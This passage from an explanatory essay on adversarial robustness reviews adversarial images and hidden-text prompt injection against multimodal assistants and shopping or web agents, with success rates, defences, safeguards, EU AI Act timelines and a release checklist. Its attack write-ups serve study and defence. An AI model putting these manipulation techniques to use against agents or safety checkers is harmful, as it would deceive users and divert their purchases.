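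Ordinary tests can also reveal failures caused by a change of equipment, if the test data include that change. The fastMRI teams had trained their networks on Siemens scans, and many did poorly on scans from GE machines, whose files lacked some of the data that the networks had been trained to use. The organisers had seen this difference lower SSIM by as much as 0.1 to 0.4 when developers didn't adjust for it. Similarly, Antun and colleagues ran networks at settings the developers hadn't used in training and found, without any adversarial perturbation, that extra measurements made some reconstructions worse.

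## Models that read images and text and act on them

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer questions about a photograph or a screenshot. Some also work as agents, which carry out tasks for a user by clicking and typing. These systems can produce any text and take actions such as buying a product, so an attacker can aim for much more than the wrong label a classifier might give. The attacker doesn't have to be the user, because an agent that shops online looks at pictures that strangers have uploaded, and any of them could be an adversarial example.

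### How an image reaches a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of numbers that the model acquired in training. To make the model work with pictures, developers add an image encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, study LLaVA, an open model that works as follows:

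1. An encoder called CLIP divides the image into small squares and computes a vector for each. An image of 336 by 336 pixels contains 24 × 24 = 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels.
2. A projection layer converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors.
3. The language model processes them together with the vectors for the user's words and computes a probability for every possible next token.

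Each of these calculations has a gradient, so an attacker who knows the weights can work out how every pixel value affects the probability of a chosen sentence. The image vectors don't have to match entries in any list, so a slight change to the pixels moves them slightly, and the attacker can build up many such changes.

Text is harder to search than images because each token's vector comes from a fixed table. Suppose the original word has the vector (1, 0) and another word has (0, 1). A gradient step might produce (0.9, 0.1), but no word has that vector, and the nearest word is the original. The attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the results. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences of ten tokens. Swapping a word may also change the meaning for a human reader, whereas changing a pixel by one brightness level doesn't change what a person sees in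 an image.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that gradient methods are less effective on text for this reason, and that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. That may be changing, since *Claudini* reported that AI agents have invented better search algorithms. Searching for inputs has also defeated safety training, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests.

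### Altered images that change a description

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, showed that an attacker could alter an image to make a model produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. With full access to its weights, they attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model that combines CLIP with a language model. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's description of the image contained the whole target sentence.

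| Target sentence | Success, ℓ∞ ε = 1/255 | Success, ℓ∞ ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

These attacks took 500 gradient steps. In a separate test with the smaller budget, the success rate rose from 12% after 100 steps to 83% after 5,000, so the 4.0% probably understates the danger. Making a description worse took far fewer steps than forcing the model to give a chosen one, and ten steps roughly halved a standard score for caption quality.

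The developers of most commercial assistants keep the weights secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, built adversarial examples using only three public versions of CLIP. For each photograph they chose a target image, such as a market scene, and changed the photograph until the encoders' vectors for it resembled those for the target. They used several of each encoder's later layers instead of only the last, and favoured changes that worked on all three encoders. They then tested the altered photographs on commercial models. The table gives the share of images whose descriptions changed to match the target.

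| Model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 72% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 79.7% |

The attack's average success rate across ten commercial models was 77.1% at the largest change allowed. A change of 16 brightness levels may be visible in smooth areas such as a clear sky, but the attack often worked with changes half that size. Newer versions of several of these models have since come out, and their rates may differ.

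An older attack, M-Attack, used the same three encoders but succeeded only 36.2% of the time, so a tester who relied on it would have found fewer than half as many failures.

Asking a model to reason for longer didn't reliably help. For GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%. The altered images also made models worse at detecting unsafe content such as violence. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, detection fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. These tests covered only the models, and a website may have other checks.

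Researchers have also tested altered images on the browser versions of these models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered image of a panda as showing a dog. Such examples show that the attack can still work after a product processes the uploaded image, but not how often it does.

### One encoder in many products

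Training an image encoder is expensive, so many developers start from a public one. If ten products use the same encoder, an adversarial image that works against it may work against all ten, even if their language models differ. Replacing a product's language model may therefore not remove the weakness.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, includes a small preliminary test of whether adversarial images built on one image encoder also work against others. Images built on CLIP succeeded about 82% of the time against CLIP itself, 52% against the related EVA-CLIP, 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT. This suggests that using a different encoder gives some protection but doesn't remove the problem. Images built on either of two open models alone fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Images built on both together fooled it 41% of the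 time, presumably because perturbations that work on two models depend more on patterns that many models share.

Encoders that different companies train on similar pictures and captions may learn similar fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed for classifiers, so the success of Nie and colleagues doesn't prove that commercial assistants contain CLIP. Nie and colleagues found strong similarities between the later layers of CLIP and those of the encoders in two open models.

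### Agents that click on the wrong thing

A wrong description does more harm when software acts on it. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) created 200 tasks in test versions of an online shop, a forum and a classified ads site. In each task, a user makes an honest request and an attacker tries to make the agent do something else, such as put a particular product in the basket. The attacker can change one image, covering less than 5% of the page, by up to about 16 brightness levels.

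| Agent | What the attacker knows | Tasks diverted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with a separate open captioner | The captioner's weights | 67% |
| GPT-4o with a separate open captioner | The captioner's weights | 31% |
| GPT-4o writing its own captions | No weights in the agent | 19% |
| GPT-4o without captions | No weights in the agent | 10% |

A captioner is a model that describes each image in words for the main model. Captioners often improve an agent's performance, but this one also gave the attacker a component with public weights. With GPT-4o, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks, so testing the captioner alone would have greatly overstated the danger to the user.

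Each task also started on the page that contained the altered image, so the rates don't measure how often a shopper's agent would come across such an image.

Some agents use a second model to check whether they have done what the user asked. Attacks diverted 31% of tasks when there was no checker and 25% when the checker received only unaltered data. When the attack also reached the checker, the share rose to 36%. A checker that receives the same page as the agent may therefore give little protection.

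In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) attacked newer agents built on open models. A language model uses attention scores to weight the parts of its input when it produces each token. Seip and Hein altered a product photograph, within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, to draw as much of the model's visual attention as possible. They averaged over different page positions and competing products, because a seller controls neither. Given five products, the agents chose the altered one 83.7% of the time on average, compared with about 20% before the attack.

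That attack requires the model's weights, but it also worked on versions that other developers had trained further. A company that adapts an open model and keeps its own weights private may still be vulnerable.

As with cars, fooling the model doesn't always change what the whole system does. Many agents number the items on a page, and the model answers with a command such as "click 21". A program discards the rest of the answer and clicks item 21. If an online shop reorders its products, 21 may refer to a different item, and an attack that made the model answer "click 21" would miss its target. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, counted only the actions that the browser carried out. By this measure, the two earlier visual attacks they tested each succeeded at most 17.4% of the time on average.

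The low rate was due more to the weakness of those attacks than to the robustness of the agents. Han and colleagues took account of how the program extracts the command and designed images that worked across many page layouts. These images succeeded 91.9% of the time on average, in 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and in a test environment. The attacker needs the agent's code and the weights of an open model, although the images also fooled some models that the researchers hadn't used to make them. Three existing defences had little effect. Defences that the researchers adapted to this attack reduced its success only when they also made the agents substantially worse at ordinary tasks.

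### Instructions hidden in an image

An attacker can also write an instruction on the image, such as a line in small, pale print that reads "choose this product". This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places commands in material that a model reads. The model reads the words correctly but treats them as if they came from the user. An imperceptible perturbation, by contrast, contains no words and works because the encoder is unstable.

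The two weaknesses need different remedies. A more stable encoder would still read the hidden sentence. Software that extracts text from images might catch the sentence but would not detect a perturbed photograph. Developers should therefore test for each weakness separately.

One attack can exploit both, as in the captioner experiment, where a perturbation made the captioner output the attacker's text and the main model then relied on it. Wu and colleagues diverted GPT-4o in 40% of tasks by putting adversarial text into a product description, without altering any image. They suspect that GPT-4o resisted better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

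### More stable image encoders

Developers can adversarially train the encoder so that small changes to an image affect its vectors less. Malik and colleagues compared several such encoders in LLaVA, using white-box attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The caption score measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Caption score, unaltered | Caption score, attacked | Correct answers, unaltered | Correct answers, attacked |
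|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE, a more robust version of CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, plus adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE's vectors stay close to those of CLIP, so developers can put it into an existing model without retraining the rest. Keeping them close also limits how robust FARE can become. The stronger encoder needed adversarial training on web-scale images and captions, and the researchers then had to train LLaVA to work with it.

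Accuracy on unaltered images falls modestly on average, but the loss varies by task. For questions about text in photographs, accuracy fell from 42.9% with ordinary CLIP to 39.0% with the stronger encoder and 31.0% with FARE. Even the most robust version in the table answered about 70% of questions incorrectly under attack. These results come from a small open model, so the loss may differ for a large commercial one.

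Adversarial training of the language model can't make up for a fragile encoder. In an experiment with ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this training reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero.

A defence that takes less computation is to add random noise to each image before the encoder processes it. This raised the ordinary model's scores under attack to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. It did not protect the model against an attacker who knew everything about the defence. Noise is therefore more useful against images that attackers have prepared for other systems than against attackers who study this one.

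### When a typing error changes the answer

Language models can also be unstable when nobody is attacking them. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied prompt details such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". They tried ten formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and on one task it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B.

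Newer models are more stable on average but still make more mistakes when their input is changed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice tests. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Extra characters around the question | Added context | Paraphrases | Average |
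|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Larger model size helps with some changes more than others. Extra characters such as quotation marks and line breaks lowered the small Llama model's score by 21.6 points and the large one's by 6.7, but typing errors harmed both. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also reports that larger models within a series are less sensitive, as are models trained for conversation. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

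These differences can affect which model a developer buys. A single change to the wording altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to how instructions are worded comes from the scoring. A rigid scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. On one test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 wordings of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Human annotators largely agreed with that model's judgments.

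This weakens the older findings, including those of Sclar and colleagues, who scored models partly by the probabilities they assigned to fixed answers. It conflicts less with the newer findings, because Hua and colleagues tested reworded instructions, and paraphrases had little effect on most models in *Brittlebench*. The most consistent losses there came from typing errors.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change with the wording. The human annotators checked 300 questions, each with all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average, as they did when Wani and colleagues shifted images by a few pixels.

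### Why robustness is harder to define and measure

To test an image classifier, a tester can set a limit on how much an image may be changed, search for changes within that limit, and count the wrong labels. Rando and colleagues argue that each of these steps is harder with language models.

**Defining a failure.** A photograph of a cat has a correct label, but people disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful or misleading. Text also has no natural budget, or limit on how much an attacker can change the input, because an attacker can send a language model any text. Proofs of robustness and adversarial training both depend on a budget, so they are difficult to apply.

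Researchers use another language model to judge the answers, because people can't read millions of them. The judge can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. A model can also look safe by refusing every request, so testers have to measure whether it is still useful.

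In Nie and colleagues' test of commercial assistants, each assistant described the altered image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a successful attack. A stricter threshold would have given lower success rates for the same images.

Repeating a test can be hard because companies don't always announce updates to their products, and a product may contain filters that outsiders can't see. A tester who gets a different result a month later may not know whether the model, a filter or chance caused the difference.

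Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that progress is slower because researchers are finally working on real security problems instead of an artificial one about pixels, and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that the second view may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones. They recommend studying narrower problems with a precise definition of success.

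Tests of agents are more precise than tests of conversation. In the shopping experiment by Seip and Hein, the attacker could change one image by at most eight brightness levels, and the agent either chose the product or didn't, so no judge had to interpret the result. The conclusion is narrow, however, because the same agent might resist the altered photograph and still follow an instruction in a product review.

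## Deciding whether a system is ready to deploy

Once testing is complete, a developer can release the system, restrict its use or hold it back. A network that attackers can fool may still be acceptable to release if hardly anyone has a reason to attack it, if its mistakes do little harm, or if other parts of the system catch them. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but it can make the product worse overall because it usually leads to more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

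### When hardening pays for itself

Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10 allow a rough estimate. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, hardening lowered clean accuracy by 7.59 percentage points, and the hardened networks got 53.44% of images right under attack. Assume that an ordinary network fails under every attack, and let q be the share of inputs that someone attacks. For every 100 inputs, hardening then

- causes 7.59 × (1 − q) extra errors on unaltered inputs;
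- prevents 53.44 × q errors on attacked inputs.

These are equal when q = 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12%. If all errors are equally serious, hardening is worthwhile only when people attack more than about one input in eight.

An error that an attacker causes may do far more damage than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the threshold becomes

q = 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44k).

For k = 100, the threshold is about 0.14%, or one input in 700. At that threshold, for every 100,000 inputs, hardening prevents about 76 errors under attack and causes about 7,600 ordinary ones. These balance in the calculation, but users might not tolerate so many extra mistakes.

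The same calculation for the other groups of networks in Bunzel's comparison gives quite different thresholds:

| Images and budget | Threshold if all errors cost the same | Threshold if an attacked error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.4% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 15.4% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.2% | 0.54% |

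A developer can't do this calculation without knowing how accurate an ordinary network would have been. Bunzel gives the example of a hardened network with a clean accuracy of 84%, which may have lost two percentage points or ten. A company might accept a two-point loss in exchange for protection, but a ten-point loss could make the product unusable. With a robust accuracy of 53.44% and equal costs, the threshold would be 3.6% for the two-point loss and 15.8% for the ten-point loss.

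For the speed-limit camera described earlier, a threshold of 0.14% would mean that a driver who passes 20 signs a day meets a tampered one about every 35 days. That is far more tampering than the evidence suggests, so hardening the camera's network would probably do more harm than good unless a misreading caused by an attacker were much worse than 100 ordinary errors.

### What the calculation leaves out

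The 53.44% figure covers only pixel changes within a fixed limit. If real attackers blur logos or put stickers on signs, hardening may prevent few of their attacks, and the product would lose accuracy on unaltered images for almost no benefit.

An ordinary network doesn't fail under every attack either, especially if the attacker has to build the adversarial examples on a substitute network. Suppose such attacks fool the ordinary network 20% of the time and the hardened one 5% of the time. Hardening prevents only 15 errors per 100 attacks, and the threshold rises from 12% to 34% if all errors count equally.

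The calculation also treats each attack as a single attempt on an image chosen at random. A spammer can try many messages and needs only one to get through. If each attempt on the hardened network fails 53.44% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the probability that ten in a row fail is about 0.2%, so hardening would delay this spammer but not stop them. The share of attacked inputs may also change after release, because people attack a product more often once they learn that attacks succeed.

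Developers should therefore replace the averages with measurements of their own product under the attacks in its threat model. They will rarely know q, but they can try a range of plausible values. If hardening is worthwhile at every value, or at none, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, they should compare hardening with the cost of adding safeguards elsewhere in the system.

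### Safeguards around the network

| Safeguard | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | A radar, laser scanner or map contradicts the camera's wrong answer. | The second source has the same weakness, or the software trusts the wrong one. |
| Consistency over time | The software ignores an answer that appears in only a few frames. | A pattern designed for many views fools the network in most frames. |
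| Limits on queries | The product blocks anyone who submits many slightly different inputs. | The attacker practises on a substitute, buys a copy of the product or uses many accounts. |
| Human review | A person recognises an altered image that the network gets wrong. | The software forwards only uncertain answers, and the attack produces a confident one. |
| Safe fallback | The system slows down, asks for help or refuses to act. | The system doesn't notice the error, or an attacker triggers the fallback on purpose. |
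| Monitoring after release | The developer discovers new failures and corrects them. | Nobody learns the right answer, or the harm comes before the correction. |

A second sensor adds more protection the more independent its errors are from the first's. Suppose an attack fools a camera's network 47% of the time, and a radar gives the same wrong answer 2% of the time for unrelated reasons. Both are then wrong in about 0.9% of attacks. If the radar is replaced by a second camera network that makes the same mistake in 60% of the cases where the first one fails, that figure rises to about 28%.

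A disagreement between two sources shows that something is wrong but not which source is right, so the system needs a third source or a fallback. A fallback can itself cause harm. For example, one pattern triggered emergency braking in half a second. Testers should therefore also try to trigger the fallback when nothing is wrong.

Human review works better if the software sends people a random sample of confident answers as well as the uncertain ones. Checking the sample won't stop an individual attack, but it can reveal a pattern of attacks. Monitoring depends on how soon the right answer becomes known. A user may report a phishing page within hours, but a missed tumour may stay hidden for months.

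### Whether a good system can contain an imperfect network

Kevin Eykholt, who led the stop-sign experiment, has since argued with Ahmed and other colleagues that researchers ask too much of defences (*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, 2024). They point out that tests usually give the attacker full knowledge of the network and unlimited queries, so a single defence has to make the network almost perfect. In practice, the network is a small part of a larger system, and security engineers combine several imperfect defences, each of which makes the attack harder or gives the defender more time to respond.

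Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on a network that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, was assumed to know the network's weights. In a more limited version, the attacker also knew roughly 24,700 record requests, about 30% of a week's total. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140 requests. The attacker would probably need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the network.

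They also note that an attacker usually has to probe a system before fooling it, and that current attacks do so conspicuously. Simple checks for unusual queries stopped some attacks before they started, although the researchers accept that such checks won't suit every product. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole system, based on their evaluation of a machine-learning product deployed at large scale. They warn that standard security practices are hard to apply to software with learned components.

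The main objection is that safeguards may share the network's weakness, since adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others. In the experiments with web agents, adding a second model as a checker made matters slightly worse when the attack reached both models. The stereo cameras were vulnerable even when they used conventional matching software instead of a neural network. Detecting suspicious queries also doesn't stop an attacker who prepares the attack elsewhere, such as on a car of the same model or a public image encoder.

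Eykholt and colleagues are right that a network doesn't have to withstand every conceivable attack before anyone can use it. But a developer can't assume that a safeguard will catch the network's errors just because it is a separate component. The test team has to attack the network and its safeguards together, with the knowledge and access that a real attacker could obtain. That probably excludes the weights in the hospital's case, but includes them for a weather model whose developers have published them.

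### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses adversarial examples more explicitly than the other rules discussed here. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

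The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans can help. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not specify a perturbation budget, attack method or permitted failure rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and calls for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

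As of December 2026, providers don't yet have to comply with Article 15. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, education and employment | 2 December 2027 |
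| Products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Products covered by Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Not directly; EU laws for each industry are to include similar requirements |

Older products can remain exempt from these requirements for much longer. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A private buyer in 2029 therefore can't assume that a product on sale meets Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

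Developers also lack official instructions for testing. Under the Act, a system is presumed to meet a requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a quality management standard in October 2026, but the others were still in development.

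The Omnibus also confirms that a product automatically meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. This second route doesn't cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy or resilience to accidental errors. A reviewer should also check whether the security tests behind the declaration included adversarial examples.

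### Medical devices and vehicles

For medical devices, the AI Act will apply alongside the existing device laws. The Act covers AI that is a safety component or is itself the device, if the device laws require an outside body to assess the product. That assessment will then include Article 15's requirements. However, the European Commission can limit those requirements where device laws and other product laws already give equal or better protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2027.

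Vehicle manufacturers will instead have to follow rules that the Commission adopts under vehicle law. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in those rules. These articles have applied since July 2026, but they set no numerical limit on how often a car may misread an altered sign. The Omnibus also lets member states permit road tests to check vehicle AI systems against the Act's requirements.

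Under the amended definition, a feature that only assists the user isn't normally a safety component, but it is if its failure would endanger health or safety. This matters for products like the speed-limit camera. A manufacturer might argue that the display only assists the driver, while a regulator might reply that showing 80 in a 50 km/h zone is dangerous. The manufacturer's argument would be much harder to make if the car set its own speed.

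### A shared vocabulary for attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It calls the use of adversarial examples "evasion" and gives it the identifier NISTAML.022. Black-box evasion has a separate identifier, NISTAML.025, and prompt injection through material that a model reads has another.

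A customer can use these identifiers in a contract to state which attacks a supplier must test. But the guide has no legal force, and it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. It also excludes failures without an attacker, so a test plan based only on it would miss errors caused by fog or image shifts, as well as invented details in scans. When NIST announced an earlier edition, it warned that developers had "no foolproof defense".

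### Demands without numbers

Bastounis and colleagues object to "generically-worded, unquantified" rules on reliability. They argue that such rules must acknowledge the theorems showing that instability is unavoidable under certain conditions. If a law simply demands resilience, a developer may be unable to comply, and an inspector cannot tell how much is enough.

Article 15 partly avoids the first problem, because words such as "appropriate" let the requirement depend on what is technically possible. But they also make the second problem worse. One developer might test a network with random noise and another with an adaptive attack, and both could claim an appropriate level of robustness, although only the second had looked seriously for the worst case.

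The theorems can't supply the missing number, since nobody knows the limit for real photographs, but that doesn't excuse developers from investigating how their products fail. A workable standard could require each developer to state the perturbations, the attack and the permitted failure rate for its product, then report the result. Regulators could set stricter limits for more dangerous uses without choosing one figure for every network. Article 15 already requires providers to declare accuracy, but not expressly robust accuracy.

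### Release, restrict or hold back

Suppose the speed-limit camera passes its tests for weather and image shifts, but the test team's stickers cause dangerous misreadings on 12 of 100 signs, and the requirement allows only five. Making the network robust to small pixel changes may not help with stickers, so the developer decides to check the camera's readings against a map.

The simplest rule would be to leave the display blank whenever the camera and the map disagree. But if the map is out of date for 2% of signs, drivers would see no limit at those signs, which breaks the requirement that at most 1% cause a failure of this kind. It might be better to show the lower of the two numbers, because the map would then cause a failure only where the old limit was lower than the new one. If this applies to 0.4% of signs, the camera can cause failures at up to another 0.6%.

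The test team should then repeat its attack on the combined system. The team may look for places where the map shows too high a limit, because a sticker would still work there. If the system passes, the developer can release it as a display. The developer would need to make a new decision before letting the car set its own speed, because the driver could no longer notice a wrong number before the car acted on it.

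Restrictions have to match the failure they are meant to prevent. A company could let a shopping agent fill a basket but require the user to approve the purchase. The user would probably notice if the agent chose a lawnmower instead of a kettle, but probably wouldn't notice if an altered photograph led it to choose one seller's kettle over four similar ones. To guard against this, the company could restrict the agent to shops that check their sellers' images, or give the user a comparison that doesn't depend on those images.

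A developer should hold a system back if someone has a reason to attack it, a single successful attack could cause serious harm, and no safeguard has withstood an attack on the whole system. The same applies if the tests were too weak to show whether a safeguard works.

### What a reviewer should see before release

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a German research institute's guide to compliance, lists yes-or-no checks, such as whether the developer has documented error rates and completed robustness test reports. These are useful for finding missing documents, but the developers of several broken defences had test reports too. A reviewer should therefore ask for enough detail to judge the tests themselves:

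1. A requirement, written before testing, that states the intended use, the conditions, the threat model and the permitted failure rates.
2. Proof that the tested version, including its weights and image processing, is the one the developer will release.
3. Clean accuracy on data from the equipment and places where people will use the product, with the number of independent examples.
4. The accuracy of a comparable ordinary network, if the developer has hardened this one.
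5. Separate results for each condition and each dangerous type of error, with expert inspection where an average score could hide a failure.
6. Attack results at several budgets, including the settings, the number of starting points and the checks for gradient masking.
7. A report from an independent team that designed attacks for this particular defence, including what it tried without success and why those attempts failed.
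8. For any certificate, the norm, the budget, the share of inputs it covers and the result of a check with a second tool.
9. Tests of the complete product in which the team attacked the network and the safeguards together, and tried to trigger the fallback on purpose.
10. A cost estimate that shows how the decision changes with the share of attacked inputs and the damage per error.
11. The product's legal classification, the dates that apply to it and the evidence behind each declaration of compliance.
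12. A monitoring plan that names who will investigate failures, how quickly they can deliver a correction and what result would make them withdraw the product.
13. A list of the known failures that remain, signed by the person who accepts responsibility for releasing the product with them.
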